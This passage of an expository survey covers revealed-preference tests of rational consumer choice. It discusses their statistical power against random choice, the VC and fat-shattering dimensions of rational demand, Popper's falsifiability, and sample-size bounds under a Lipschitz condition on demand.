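| 25th percentile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 75th percentile | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 90th percentile | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Actual mean or median of each year | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is what one would expect if budgets at actual average spending seldom cross. Once Blundell and colleagues placed the budgets well, they found violations at every starting level, though none is significant at the 5 percent level. They conclude that the data fit GARP over long periods. The support is weak for the richest households, because their estimates are the least precise and a real violation would be hard to tell from sampling error.

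The bundles in this test are also averages over thousands of households, and even Becker's random consumers look rational on average. The 10,000 rejections are for individual simulated consumers, so they are weak evidence about the power of the test that Blundell and colleagues ran on the survey.

Well-placed budgets help with measurement as well as testing. With data on the median household's spending in each year, revealed preference shows only that the cost of the 1974 median standard of living rose by a factor of between 3.99 and 5.65 by 1993. Using the estimated curves narrows the range to between 5.38 and 5.49, leaving out the 1986 curves because they conflict with those for 1985.

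### Fixed and random budgets in experiments

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the budgets directly. Heufer (2009), in *Essays on Revealed Preference*, describes how the designs developed. In 2002, James Andreoni and John Miller published an experiment on giving in which subjects read their prices and incomes from a sheet of paper. Every subject faced the same budgets, which the experimenters had chosen in advance. A fixed list lets the experimenter ensure that the budgets cross and gives every subject the same test, but it is usually short and covers only situations the experimenter thought of.

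Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, had a computer draw the budgets instead. In each of 50 rounds, each of the 93 subjects saw a budget line and clicked on a point to divide tokens between two accounts. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the tokens in that account counted. At the end it picked one round and paid the subject 50 cents for each token that counted.

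The computer drew budget lines at random from those that met at least one axis at 50 tokens or more and neither axis above 100. This rule is a sampling distribution μ in the sense used earlier. Assuming the end points are uniform over the allowed range, 39 percent of pairs of lines are nested and 61 percent cross. Without the 50-token minimum, half of all pairs would be nested.

Choi and colleagues measured power by simulating, for the real design and each of two shorter ones, 25,000 consumers who choose at random. The table gives the percentage who scored well on consistency with rational choice.

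| Choices per consumer | No violation | Efficiency index above 0.95 | Efficiency index above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.2 | 37.3 | 50.6 |
| 25 | 4.3 | 14.3 | 28.9 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

With 50 choices, random consumers had an average efficiency index of 0.60, while only nine of the 93 real subjects scored below 0.80. With ten choices, an index of 0.95 would have been weak evidence of rational choice, since more than a third of random consumers score higher.

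Randomly drawn budgets make it harder to compare people. One subject may get budget lines that cross near the middle, while another gets mostly nested ones. Mahmood and Rehbeck (2022), in *Correcting for Random Budgets in Revealed Preference Experiments*, point out that the second subject may look more rational only because the test was easier. The usual benchmark doesn't correct for this, because it compares every subject with the same group of simulated subjects, each with its own budgets.

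They correct for this by simulating 500 random consumers on each subject's own budgets and ranking the subject among them. In the data from Choi and colleagues, the average efficiency index of these simulated consumers ranged from 0.58 for one subject's budgets to 0.72 for another's, so the tests differed in strength even though each used 50 budgets.

The correction changed the rankings modestly. About 85 percent of subjects scored better than at least 95 percent of the random consumers under either benchmark, and most of the others ranked lower after the correction. For another score, the size of the largest set of a subject's choices that satisfies GARP, the correction raised the rankings.

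Mahmood and Rehbeck suggest that the two benchmarks differ on average because the common one simulates only one set of choices per list of budgets. That explanation seems insufficient. If the simulated budgets came from the same distribution as the real ones, the common benchmark should be close to the average of the personal ones, because 25,000 repetitions remove almost all the noise. But for the second score, the common benchmark was 36.4 choices out of 50, while the personal benchmarks ranged from 32.7 to slightly above 36. The simulated budgets probably had a slightly different distribution from those in the laboratory.

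Mahmood and Rehbeck also examined a survey of 1,182 people in the Netherlands, each with 25 random budgets. Subjects with easier budgets scored higher, but controlling for this in a regression hardly changed the links between consistency and education, age or income. Luck with the budgets is unrelated to those traits, so in a large sample it adds noise without biasing comparisons between groups. It still matters when comparing the rationality of two individuals. For future experiments, they suggest drawing one random list of budgets in advance and giving it to everyone. The experimenter can then throw out nested budgets and add new ones beforehand until the power is high enough.

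### What happens with more goods

Crawford and Tian show that random choices fail GARP less often when there are more goods. They measure the share of all possible spending patterns that satisfy GARP, which is one minus Bronars's power. In their illustration with two budgets, this share is 0.82 with two goods and 0.95 after they add a third. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, subtract the same share from the pass rate to get predictive success.

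Adding goods to the two-budget example lowers the test's power against random choice. Suppose half the goods cost 1 at the first budget and 2 at the second, the other half cost 2 and then 1, and income is 10 both times. A violation still requires spending less than a third of income on the cheaper half at each budget. A random consumer who spreads money over many goods will nearly always spend close to half on each group, just as a long run of coin tosses gives close to half heads. The power is 11.1 percent with two goods, 6.7 percent with four, 2.1 percent with ten and 0.4 percent with twenty.

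The general argument starts from a single revealed preference. Dividing each good's price-to-income ratio at observation i by its price-to-income ratio at observation j gives one number per good. The purchase at i is revealed preferred to the purchase at j if the average of these numbers, weighted by the budget shares at j, is at most 1.

Around any cycle, the ratios for each good multiply to 1. Because an arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean, the unweighted averages multiply to at least 1, and to more than 1 if relative prices change. In that case, at least one link has an unweighted average above 1. Both links in the example average 1.25. To form such a link, the consumer must concentrate spending on the goods with low ratios, which a random consumer hardly ever does when there are many goods.

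Crawford and Tian's main theorem makes this exact under two assumptions. All the price ratios lie between fixed positive numbers a and b, and every possible cycle has a link whose unweighted average is at least 1 + ε, however many goods there are. Then, for T purchases of K goods,

share of behaviour that violates GARP ≤ C e^(−cK), with c = ε²/(4(b − a)²),

where C is the number of possible cycles among T purchases. For a fixed number of purchases, the share that violates GARP shrinks exponentially as goods are added.

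The bound is loose. In the example, C is 1, ε is 0.25 and b − a is 1.5, so with twenty goods the upper bound on power is 87 percent, but the actual power is 0.4 percent. The bound falls below 5 percent only with 432 or more goods. With ten purchases, C is about 1.1 million. Crawford and Tian's second proof, which uses the Afriat inequalities, replaces C with T(T − 1), which is 90 here, but its exponential term shrinks more slowly.

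The simulations used prices based on grocery purchases by 2,100 Denver households between 1993 and 1995. With ten purchases, more than 90 percent of consumers who choose at random pass the revealed-preference test once there are nine goods. With 20 purchases, the pass rate reaches that level at 13 goods. Even with 50 purchases, 95 percent pass once there are 20 goods.

These numbers depend heavily on how much prices vary. Crawford and Tian draw a new price for every good each week from one wide distribution, so a good's price relative to income changes more than fourfold between two weeks about a third of the time. Real grocery prices surely change less, and much of the spread in the data probably reflects differences between goods and between large and small shopping trips. When Crawford and Tian halve the spread, the number of goods at which 90 percent of random consumers pass with 25 purchases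 rises from 14 to 42.

The spread of prices may also explain conflicting results for the sequential maximum power path. Blundell and colleagues rejected every random consumer with 22 goods, but in Crawford and Tian's simulation of the path with 20 goods, 99.96 percent passed. With such extreme price changes, the income needed to buy the previous bundle can rise or fall so sharply that the budgets stop crossing. The path works best when relative prices move gradually, as yearly price indices do.

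When Crawford and Tian extended the design of Choi and colleagues to 20 goods, 60 percent of random consumers passed with 25 purchases, compared with 99 percent under the grocery prices. Another remedy is to assume that the consumer's tastes split into separate groups of goods, such as food and clothing, and to test each group as well as the whole. With 24 goods and ten purchases, nearly every random consumer passes the ordinary test, but at most 73 percent pass with three groups and at most 7 percent with six. A rational consumer whose tastes don't split that way can fail this stricter test.

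All of these figures are for consumers who choose uniformly at random, which with many goods means spending money almost evenly across them. Consumers whose mistakes follow a pattern can be as easy to detect with many goods as with two. In the K-good version of the example, a shopper who always spends 80 percent of income on the more expensive half of the goods violates GARP at those two budgets, however many goods there are.

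## Why a refutable theory can be impossible to learn

Two purchases can be enough to refute rational choice. But if an analyst knows only that a consumer is rational, no number of purchases fixed in advance guarantees a decent prediction of the next one.

A theory is falsifiable if some possible data would refute it. It is learnable if an analyst can predict accurately after enough random observations, whichever member of the theory produced the data and whatever distribution μ the budgets are drawn from. For any error ε and small probability δ the analyst names, a large enough sample must bring the mean error (the average distance between predicted and actual choices, over budgets drawn from μ) below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Learning theorists call this "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning.

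Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) make a similar distinction between rationalising purchases and learning from them in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*. Afriat's construction rationalises any purchases that satisfy GARP, but the utility function it gives may predict new purchases badly.

### Shattering and VC dimension

Suppose we offer someone a series of choices between two amounts of sugar for their tea. One theory is that the person has a favourite amount and always takes the option closer to it. If they take 1 spoon over 2, their favourite is below 1.5. If they then take 4 over 3, their favourite would also have to be above 3.5, so the two choices together refute the theory.

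A theory shatters a set of questions if, for every possible list of answers, some member of the theory would give exactly those answers. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a theory is the largest number of questions it can shatter. The closest-to-favourite theory has a VC dimension of one. Each answer shows only whether the favourite lies above or below the midpoint between the two options, so with any two questions at least one pair of answers contradicts the theory.

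If we drop the assumption that too much sugar is as bad as too little, the person still likes sugar more and more up to some favourite amount and less and less beyond it. Economists call these single-peaked preferences. Taking 1 over 2 and 4 over 3 still refutes the theory. But if the questions are 1 or 6, 2 or 5, and 3 or 4, every list of answers is possible. When the favourite is 3 or 4, the theory requires 3 to be better than 2, 2 better than 1, 4 better than 5, and 5 better than 6, but it doesn't determine how 1 compares with 6, or 2 with 5. We can add as many such pairs as we like, so the VC dimension is infinite.

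*On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) uses single-peaked preferences as an example of a class with finite VC dimension. Its argument assumes that anyone who chooses 1 over 4 has a favourite below 1, but the choice shows only that the favourite is below 4. This mistake doesn't affect the paper's main results.

In 1989, Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved that, under a technical condition, a theory that predicts yes-or-no answers is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Single-peaked preferences have infinite VC dimension, so no finite sample is enough to learn them, even though two answers can refute them.

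### Why rational demand has the same problem

In the two-budget example, we can ask at each budget whether the consumer spends less than a third of income on the cheaper good. For a rational consumer, the answer can't be yes at both budgets, so rational demands don't shatter these two budgets with this question.

If prices stay at (1, 2) and income varies between 10 and 11, the budgets are nested. The consumer can therefore spend less than a third of her income on the cheaper good at any set of these incomes, more than a third at the rest, and still satisfy GARP. There are infinitely many incomes between 10 and 11, so the VC dimension for this question is infinite.

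Two consumers can answer a yes-or-no question differently while buying almost the same bundle, so an infinite VC dimension doesn't by itself mean that predictions will be far off. For quantities, learning theorists use the fat-shattering dimension, which adds a minimum gap γ. A class of choice functions shatters a list of budgets at gap γ if each budget can be given a threshold so that, for every way of labeling the budgets high or low, some function in the class is at least γ above the threshold on every high budget and at least γ below it on every low one. The fat-shattering dimension at γ is the largest number of budgets that the class can shatter at that gap.

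In the example, suppose a low choice is 2 units of the first good and a high choice is 8. At income 10 the consumer buys (2, 4) or (8, 1), and at income 11 (2, 4.5) or (8, 1.5). If the threshold is 5 at every budget, both choices are 3 units from it, so the gap is 3. Any pattern of low and high choices satisfies GARP for any number of incomes, so the fat-shattering dimension at gap 3 is infinite.

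Ties aren't necessary for these consumers to be rational. The utility function a + 2b rationalises every pattern by making the consumer indifferent between all bundles on a budget line at these prices. But Rosa Matzkin and Marcel Richter showed in 1991 that if the data contain no cycle of revealed preferences between different bundles, some strictly concave utility function makes each purchase the single best choice.

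The same problem arises with budgets that cross, even though choices on them, unlike choices on nested budgets, can violate GARP. Suppose the first good's price rises from 1 to 1 + t, the second's stays at 2, and income rises from 10 to 10 + 9t. The bundle (9, 0.5) then always costs the consumer's whole income, so any two of these budget lines cross there. A consumer who bought fewer than 9 units of the first good at the lower price and more than 9 at the higher price would violate GARP. But a consumer who buys either 2 or 8 units at each budget satisfies GARP with any combination of 2s and 8s, because below 9 units the budget lines lie one above another, as nested ones do. Rational demands therefore shatter infinitely many of these budgets too, at the same gap of 3.

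### What this means for prediction

Suppose the analyst draws budgets at random from 1,000 different incomes between 10 and 11, all at prices (1, 2). At each income, a coin toss decides whether the consumer buys 2 or 8 units of the first good. Every consumer created this way is rational.

After 100 purchases, the chance that the next income is new to the analyst is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. At a new income, the two possible bundles are 6.7 apart and equally likely, so any prediction is off by at least 3.35 on average. The mean error across all the coin-toss consumers is therefore at least 3.0, and at least one of them must have a mean error that large. An analyst with more purchases would face the same problem if the list of incomes were longer. The problem also remains if income is drawn evenly from the whole interval, because we could toss one coin for each thousandth of it.

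Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra first studied revealed preference as a learning problem in 2006. As Zadimoghaddam and Roth summarise the result, the class of all monotone utility functions has infinite fat-shattering dimension, so no method can give a useful guarantee that holds for every distribution of budgets, even with unlimited computing power. Assuming concavity doesn't help, because Afriat's theorem implies that a concave utility function can fit any finite data that a monotone one can.

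An infinite fat-shattering dimension doesn't always rule out learning. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) relates the dimension to learnability when the data need not come from any function in the class. Revealed-preference data are usually assumed to be exact, and a class with infinite dimension can then sometimes be learned. For example, suppose the distant decimal places of each consumer's every purchase encoded all their other purchases. The class of such consumers could have infinite fat-shattering dimension, yet a single exact observation would identify the consumer. Rational demand can't be learned even from exact data, because the coin-toss consumers buy exactly 2 or exactly 8 units, so one purchase gives no information about another.

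The result is about guarantees made in advance for all rational consumers at once. According to *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2022), Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 1977 that any one consumer's fitted preferences converge to the true ones as observations accumulate. But how long this takes depends on the consumer's true preferences, which the analyst doesn't know. The coin-toss consumers are hard to predict because their purchases swing by 6 units when income changes by a thousandth. Beigman and Vohra showed that limiting such swings makes demand learnable, which is why Gauthier and colleagues assume a Lipschitz constant.

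Zadimoghaddam and Roth describe another reason to distrust a utility function that fits well, based on 2011 work by Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman. Whenever some utility function rationalises a set of purchases, one that is easy for a computer to maximise does too. If the consumer's true utility function is hard to maximise, the easy one can't predict all the consumer's choices, because maximising it would then be a quick way to solve the hard problem.

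### Popper's dimension and Vapnik's

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, the philosopher Karl Popper proposed measuring how falsifiable a theory is by the number of observations needed to refute it. A theory has dimension d if no d observations can refute it but some d + 1 can. Popper argued that we should prefer theories that are easier to refute because they give more information about the world.

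Popper dimension sounds a lot like VC dimension, but *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) shows that the two can differ. Its example is the theory that a straight line separates the points labelled plus from the points labelled minus. A line can separate any three points that don't lie on one line, whatever their labels. No set of four points allows this for every labelling. In a square, for example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The VC dimension is therefore 3. But three points on a line, labelled plus, minus, plus, refute the theory, while two points never do, so its Popper dimension is 2.

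A theory's Popper dimension depends on the smallest set of observations that could refute it, and its VC dimension depends on the largest set that couldn't. Rational choice has a Popper dimension of 1, because no single purchase can refute it but some pairs can. Its VC dimension is infinite, because there are arbitrarily large sets of observations that couldn't refute it.

Popper also linked falsifiability to having few adjustable parameters, and treated sine waves as simple. Suppose a theory labels each number x plus or minus according to the sign of sin(bx), with b as its only parameter. No value of b gives the labels plus, plus, minus, plus at 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the theory is falsifiable. But for any n, one can choose n points so that each possible labelling of them is produced by some value of b, so the VC dimension is infinite.

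Corfield and colleagues consider that Popper may have been careless, or may have been interested in a different activity from the one learning theory studies. Learning theory is mostly about an analyst who receives data passively and wants reliable predictions, whereas Popper's scientist looks for observations that would refute a theory. Suppose someone claims that a flat surface separates women from men by weight, height and waist. The scientist has found a woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm and a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm, and now looks for a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. The man's measurements would then lie halfway between the two women's, so no flat surface could separate them. An experimenter who chooses the second budget so that it crosses the first is likewise looking for an observation that could refute the theory.

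*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (Dale 2022) gives an example of a hypothesis that can always be refuted but may never be tested. It requires a no at every even-numbered place in an endless list of yes-or-no observations. Whatever has happened so far, the next even-numbered observation could refute it. But it allows every pattern at the odd-numbered places, so somebody who sees only those would never test it. Somebody who can choose what to observe can test it immediately.

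Dale also defines the "surprise" of a hypothesis as the fraction of possible patterns it rules out in a given sample. If the VC dimension is finite, surprise approaches 1 as the sample grows, whatever observations it contains. With 20 points in the plane, for example, straight lines can produce at most 1,351 of the 1,048,576 possible labellings, so surprise is at least 99.8 percent. If the VC dimension is infinite, some samples of every size have zero surprise. For rational choice, purchases at fixed prices are one example.

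### A stronger kind of falsifiability

*Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable* (Balduzzi 2014) does not contradict this, despite its title, because it uses a stricter definition of "falsifiable". The fraction of patterns a theory rules out must tend to 1 as the sample grows, even if the sample of each size is the one on which the theory rules out the fewest patterns.

Balduzzi also defines a score for a theory's falsifiability on a given sample. For each possible labelling of the observations, some member of the theory gets the fewest labels wrong. The score is twice the share that member gets wrong, averaged over all labellings. It is 0 if the theory can match every labelling, and it approaches 1 if its best member does hardly better than guessing.

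For four points in the plane with no three on a line, straight lines match 14 of the 16 labellings and get one point wrong in the other two. The average share of mistakes across all 16 is 1/32, so the score is 1/16.

A theory's predictive risk is how much more often the best prediction strategy errs than the theory's best member, chosen in hindsight. Balduzzi proves that, for a given sample size, this risk is at most 1 minus the theory's falsifiability on the worst sample of that size. A theory with low predictive risk can still predict badly if none of its members fits the world.

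If we record only whether purchases are high or low, the worst sample for rational choice is again a list of budgets at fixed prices. The theory can fit every pattern of high and low purchases on such a list, so its falsifiability is 0 however many purchases we observe. Balduzzi's bound on its predictive risk is then 1, which no theory's risk can exceed.

### Theories of choice under uncertainty

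Basu and Echenique explain VC dimension through a theorist, Alice, and a journal editor, Bob. Alice runs an experiment in which each question offers two options, and reports that her theory fits all the answers. Bob worries that she chose questions for which the theory would fit any set of answers. If the number of questions exceeds the theory's VC dimension, he can rule this out without looking at the design.

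Bob could be less suspicious if the data were choices from budgets. A budget contains many more than two options, so even if rational demands shatter a list of budgets at some high and low quantities, other choices from those budgets may violate GARP. The crossing budgets through (9, 0.5) are an example.

Basu and Echenique apply the idea to bets that pay different amounts in different states of the world, such as rain or sunshine. They compare three theories, all for people who care only about the money:

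- Under expected utility, a person assigns a probability to each state and picks the bet with the higher average payoff.
- Under Choquet expected utility, the weights that a person puts on events need not add up as probabilities do, which lets the theory describe people who dislike unknown odds.
- Under max–min expected utility, a person has several probability distributions in mind and judges each bet by its worst average payoff.

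| Theory | VC dimension, 10 states | VC dimension, 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | at most 10 | at most 20 |
| Choquet expected utility | 252 to 1,025 | 184,756 to 1,048,577 |
| Max–min expected utility | infinite | infinite |

The Choquet numbers are large because the weights on different events can vary freely. With ten states, there are 252 events with exactly five states. None of these events contains another, so the theory doesn't restrict how their weights compare. Suppose a person is offered a bet on each of these events that wins 50 cents if the event happens and loses 50 cents otherwise. The person accepts if the weight on the event is at least one half, so any pattern of acceptances and refusals is possible.

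A single choice of a bet that pays less in every state refutes max–min expected utility, but with three or more states the theory's VC dimension is infinite. Basu and Echenique construct bets that win in the first two states and lose in the third, such as (0.5, 0.75, −0.25), with payoffs that lie along a curve. A person who accepts some bets under this theory must also accept any mixture of them. Because of the curve, no bet in the set is a mixture of the others, even with sure gains added, so accepting some of them never commits the person to accepting another. With only two states, the VC dimension is 2.

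The 1989 theorem implies that expected utility and Choquet expected utility are learnable, but max–min with three or more states is not. The required sample grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, so with 20 states, learning Choquet expected utility takes thousands of times as many answers as learning expected utility. Nunez and Schneider (2024) show in *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension and Learnability of the Hurwicz Decision Criterion* that the Hurwicz criterion, another theory of choice under uncertainty, is also learnable.

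Max–min expected utility becomes learnable if the analyst limits how complicated the set of probability distributions can be, for example by assuming it is a polygon, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, with at most a fixed number of corners. Allowing for risk aversion as well would raise the VC dimension of all three theories.

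## How smooth demand bounds the error of any model that fits

If an analyst can rule out sudden swings in demand like those of the coin-toss consumers, a purchase at one budget limits what the consumer could buy at nearby budgets. With enough purchases, nearly every budget likely to come up is close to one in the data.

### The Lipschitz condition

A choice function x has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two budgets (p, I) and (p′, I′),

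‖x(p, I) − x(p′, I′)‖ ≤ L × the distance between (p, I) and (p′, I′).

The left side is the straight-line distance between the two bundles. The distance between budgets is also a straight-line distance, with prices and income as coordinates. Gauthier and colleagues assume that the analyst knows L, and that prices and incomes stay within fixed ranges that exclude zero.

Any two purchases give a lower bound on L. The consumer who buys (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 4) at prices (2, 1) moves 1.41 units between budgets that are 1.41 apart, so L is at least 1. For the pair (2, 4) and (4, 2), which violates GARP, L is at least 2. For the coin-toss consumers, L is at least 6,700, and the bound is higher if the list of incomes is finer.

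The condition excludes every choice function that jumps, such as that of the shopper who spends 80 percent of income on the more expensive good. It also excludes some rational consumers. Someone who sees no difference between two brands of salt buys only the cheaper one, and switches completely when the other becomes cheaper. A household's demand for refrigerators also jumps, because it buys them whole.

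Smooth demand still allows plenty of irrational behaviour. Suppose a shopper spends the share p₁²/(p₁² + p₂²) of income on the first good and the rest on the second. With an income of 10, this shopper buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), the same violating pair as before. But the purchases change gradually at every price, and L is 0.5 if income is 1 and both prices are at least 1.

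### Recovering preferences from demand

The condition goes back to 1977, when Mas-Colell asked in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior* whether a rational consumer's complete demand function, with a choice for every budget, determines the preferences behind it. Mas-Colell showed that it doesn't always, by constructing two different preference rankings, both strictly convex and favouring more of every good, that lead to the same purchase at every budget.

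Mas-Colell ruled out such cases with a condition on preferences, which *Identification of preferences, demand and equilibrium with finite data* (Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2020) restates. Within any bounded region away from zero, the gap between two nearby indifference curves (sets of bundles that the consumer likes equally) can be at most H times as wide at one place as at another, for some fixed number H. Two different rankings that satisfy this condition never produce the same demand function.

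The speed at which demand changes matters when we try to draw an indifference curve from demand alone. Suppose prices change slightly from some starting budget, and income is adjusted so that the consumer can just afford the old bundle. The new choice lies almost on the same indifference curve. Repeating this with ever smaller steps traces out the curve, but each step leaves income slightly off. If purchases respond to income at a limited rate, these errors stay small and the steps settle on a single curve. Without that limit, a tiny error can lead to a different curve. Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa used a limit on the response to income for this purpose in 1971. In *Recoverability revisited*, Hosoya (2020) showed that demand with such a limit and a wide enough range comes from exactly one preference of a suitable kind, and constructed a utility function for it.

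Mas-Colell's condition can't apply to an irrational consumer, who has no indifference curves. Gauthier and colleagues therefore limit how strongly the choice function itself responds to prices as well as income. They also need the same L for all consumers, whereas Mas-Colell's H may differ between consumers.

### Deriving the error bound

Suppose the true choice function g has Lipschitz constant L, and the analyst finds another function f with the same constant that fits every observed purchase. The following argument bounds how far f can be from g at unobserved budgets, without using learning theory.

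1. Divide the range of possible budgets into N cells, each with diameter at most η, so that no two budgets in a cell are more than η apart.
2. Take a cell that contains an observed budget. Both functions give the same bundle there. Moving to any other budget in the cell changes each function's bundle by at most Lη, so the two bundles end up at most 2Lη apart. They are that far apart only if the two functions move in opposite directions at full speed.
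3. In a cell with no observed budget, nothing limits the difference except the size of the choice set. Call its diameter D.
4. Let U be the probability that a new budget drawn from μ lands in a cell with no observations. Then the mean error under μ is at most 2Lη + D × U.

It remains to bound U. A cell with probability q stays empty through n independent draws with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so it adds q(1 − q)ⁿ to the expected value of U. This contribution is small for rare cells, because new budgets hardly ever land there, and small for common cells, because the sample almost certainly includes them. It is largest when q is about 1/n, and it never exceeds 1/(en), where e is 2.718. Adding up the cells gives

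expected U ≤ N/(en).

The bound holds for every distribution μ, and the analyst doesn't need to know μ. It also covers all fitting functions at once, because U depends only on which budgets were observed. Any L-Lipschitz function that fits the data is close to the truth if U is small, however the analyst chose it. The argument doesn't assume that anyone is rational.

### The example with two goods

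Suppose there are two goods, income is always 1, both prices lie between 1 and 2, and L = 1. This L is large enough to include every consumer who spends a fixed share of income on each good, and also the smooth irrational shopper above. The analyst wants a mean error of at most 0.1 with probability at least 0.9. For comparison, someone who splits their income equally when both prices are 1.5 buys a third of a unit of each good.

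We allow half of the error, 0.05, for the sampled cells, so 2Lη = 0.05 and η = 0.025. A square cell with a diagonal of 0.025 has sides of 0.0177, so covering the price range takes 57 cells in each direction, or 57² = 3,249 in total.

The other 0.05 is for the empty cells. Nobody with an income of 1 can buy more than one unit in total at these prices, so two choices can be at most √2 apart. U must therefore be at most 0.05/√2, or 0.0354. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that can't be negative exceeds ten times its expected value at most a tenth of the time. So an expected value of 0.00354 for U is enough, and N/(en) falls to that level when n is about 338,000.

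Halving the error to 0.05 requires a sample eight times as large, or 2.7 million observations, because there must be four times as many cells and the empty ones must hold half as much probability.

### Why 340,000 is far more than the analyst usually needs

That sample is large enough for every sampling distribution and every pair of functions with L = 1. A much smaller sample is often enough for a particular distribution.

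If prices are uniform over the square, all the cells have the same probability, so the share that stays empty falls exponentially with the number of draws. The same argument then requires about 18,000 draws instead of 338,000. Markov's inequality is also loose. With thousands of cells, the share that stays empty barely varies between samples, so its average doesn't have to be ten times smaller than the limit. Calculating the variation directly reduces the number of draws to about 11,000.

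Most of the remaining draws are needed only because the cell argument assumes that a new budget's nearest observed neighbour is a full cell diagonal away. Two demand functions that fit the data differ at a budget by at most 2L times the distance to the nearest observed budget. When n budgets are drawn uniformly from a unit square, that distance averages about 1/(2√n). By this calculation, fewer than 150 draws are enough.

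A lopsided distribution is harder. Suppose a shop charges the same prices on nine visits out of ten, and on the tenth charges prices anywhere in the square. Most of the data repeat the same budget, and the unusual budgets fill the other cells slowly. With about 34,000 draws, a distribution like this brings the expected value of U up to the bound. An analyst who knows nothing about μ has to allow for such a distribution.

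### More goods

Each extra good adds a dimension to the space of prices. With prices still between 1 and 2, income 1, L = 1, error 0.1 and confidence 0.9, the numbers grow as follows. The last column gives the approximate number of uniform draws at which the nearest-neighbour bound averages 0.1. This approximation ignores the edges of the price range, where neighbours are scarcer, so the true numbers are higher.

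| Goods | Cells | Draws, any distribution | Draws, uniform prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,249 | 340,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 343,000 | 36 million | 1,400 |
| 4 | 41 million | 4.3 billion | 22,000 |
| 5 | 5.9 billion | 610 billion | 400,000 |

Even in the favourable last column, each extra good multiplies the sample by more than ten. This exponential growth is inherent in the problem, not a flaw in the proof. Within the limit that L sets, a choice function can vary a little in each cell, and the direction can be independent from cell to cell. An analyst therefore has to observe a good share of the cells to know the function, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of goods.

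Gauthier and colleagues reach a similar bound using the fat-shattering dimension. If a class shatters two budgets at gap γ, then some function in it assigns them bundles at least 2γ apart. By the Lipschitz condition, the budgets must then be at least 2γ/L apart, and only so many budgets with that spacing fit in a bounded range. In the earlier example, with incomes between 10 and 11 and a gap of 3, a limit of L = 60 means that the class can shatter at most 11 incomes instead of infinitely many.

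With ℓ goods, the dimension is then at most a constant times (L/γ)^(ℓ+1), because a budget has ℓ prices and an income. By a theorem of Beigman and Vohra, the sample complexity is at most of the order of

(1/ε²) × [ln²(1/ε) × (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ)].

If scaling all prices and income together never changes the choice, the analyst can divide prices by income, which lowers the exponent to ℓ.

The proof needs a small repair. It uses two shattered budgets and a function that is low at the first and high at the second, and its next step is that the bundles must be far apart. That step can fail because each budget has its own threshold. If the thresholds are 10 and 0, buying 5 units at both budgets counts as low at the first and high at the second. The argument works if the function is chosen to be high at the budget with the higher threshold and low at the other.

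This formula leaves out the constant, so it can't be used to calculate the number of draws. Its advantage over the covering argument is that high confidence takes fewer extra draws, because the formula depends on ln(1/δ) where Markov's inequality gives 1/δ. But the covering bound grows a little more slowly as the error shrinks, like (1/ε)^(ℓ+2) when income varies, compared with (1/ε)^(ℓ+3) for this formula.

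### How large L is

In the two-good example, doubling L from 1 to 2 quadruples the sample to about 1.35 million. In general, the number of cells grows with L raised to the number of dimensions, so the guarantee depends heavily on L, which Gauthier and colleagues say may be hard to determine in practice.

The size of L depends largely on the range of prices. A Cobb–Douglas consumer spends a fixed share α of income I on each good, and so buys αI/p units at price p. The slope of this demand has magnitude αI/p². With α = 0.25 and I = 6, that is 1.5 at a price of 1 and 15,000 at a price of 0.01.

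These numbers are plausible for the literature. In their simulations, Gauthier and colleagues draw prices between 0.01 and 10 and incomes between 1 and 6, for consumers based on Cobb–Douglas demand for four goods. Raising L from 1.5 to 15,000 makes each cell 10,000 times narrower in every direction, so with four prices and an income there are 10²⁰ times as many cells.

L is the steepest slope anywhere in the range, so very low prices determine it, even though a price falls below 0.1 in less than 1 percent of draws. The average slope for the consumer above is only 15. An analyst who excludes very low prices in advance gets a much better guarantee for the remaining budgets.

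L also depends on the units and on whether the analyst measures quantities or budget shares. If the analyst switches from kilograms to grams, quantities become 1,000 times larger and prices 1,000 times smaller, so the slope of demand with respect to price rises by a factor of a million. A Cobb–Douglas consumer's budget shares never change, so the Lipschitz constant for shares is zero. An analyst could apply the covering argument to budget shares, but it would then bound the error in shares, and at a price of 0.01 a small error in shares can mean a large error in quantities.

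### When nobody knows L

A proposed L is too small if any two observed purchases are farther apart than it allows for their budgets, but the data can never show that L is large enough. For example, a constant of 2 fits the 80 percent shopper's purchases at the two example budgets, although no finite constant fits that shopper's purchases at all budgets. Any finite list of purchases at different budgets is compatible with some finite L, so the assumption that an unknown L exists cannot be tested.

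Kübler and colleagues studied how much an analyst can infer about a rational consumer without a known constant. They find the same tension in Mas-Colell's condition on preferences, which their results require but no finite number of observations can test. A revised version, *Exact inference from finite market data* (Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2022), replaces Mas-Colell's condition with a stronger one, that preferences are smooth. A smooth preference has a twice-differentiable utility function that rises with every good, and its indifference curves bend strictly everywhere.

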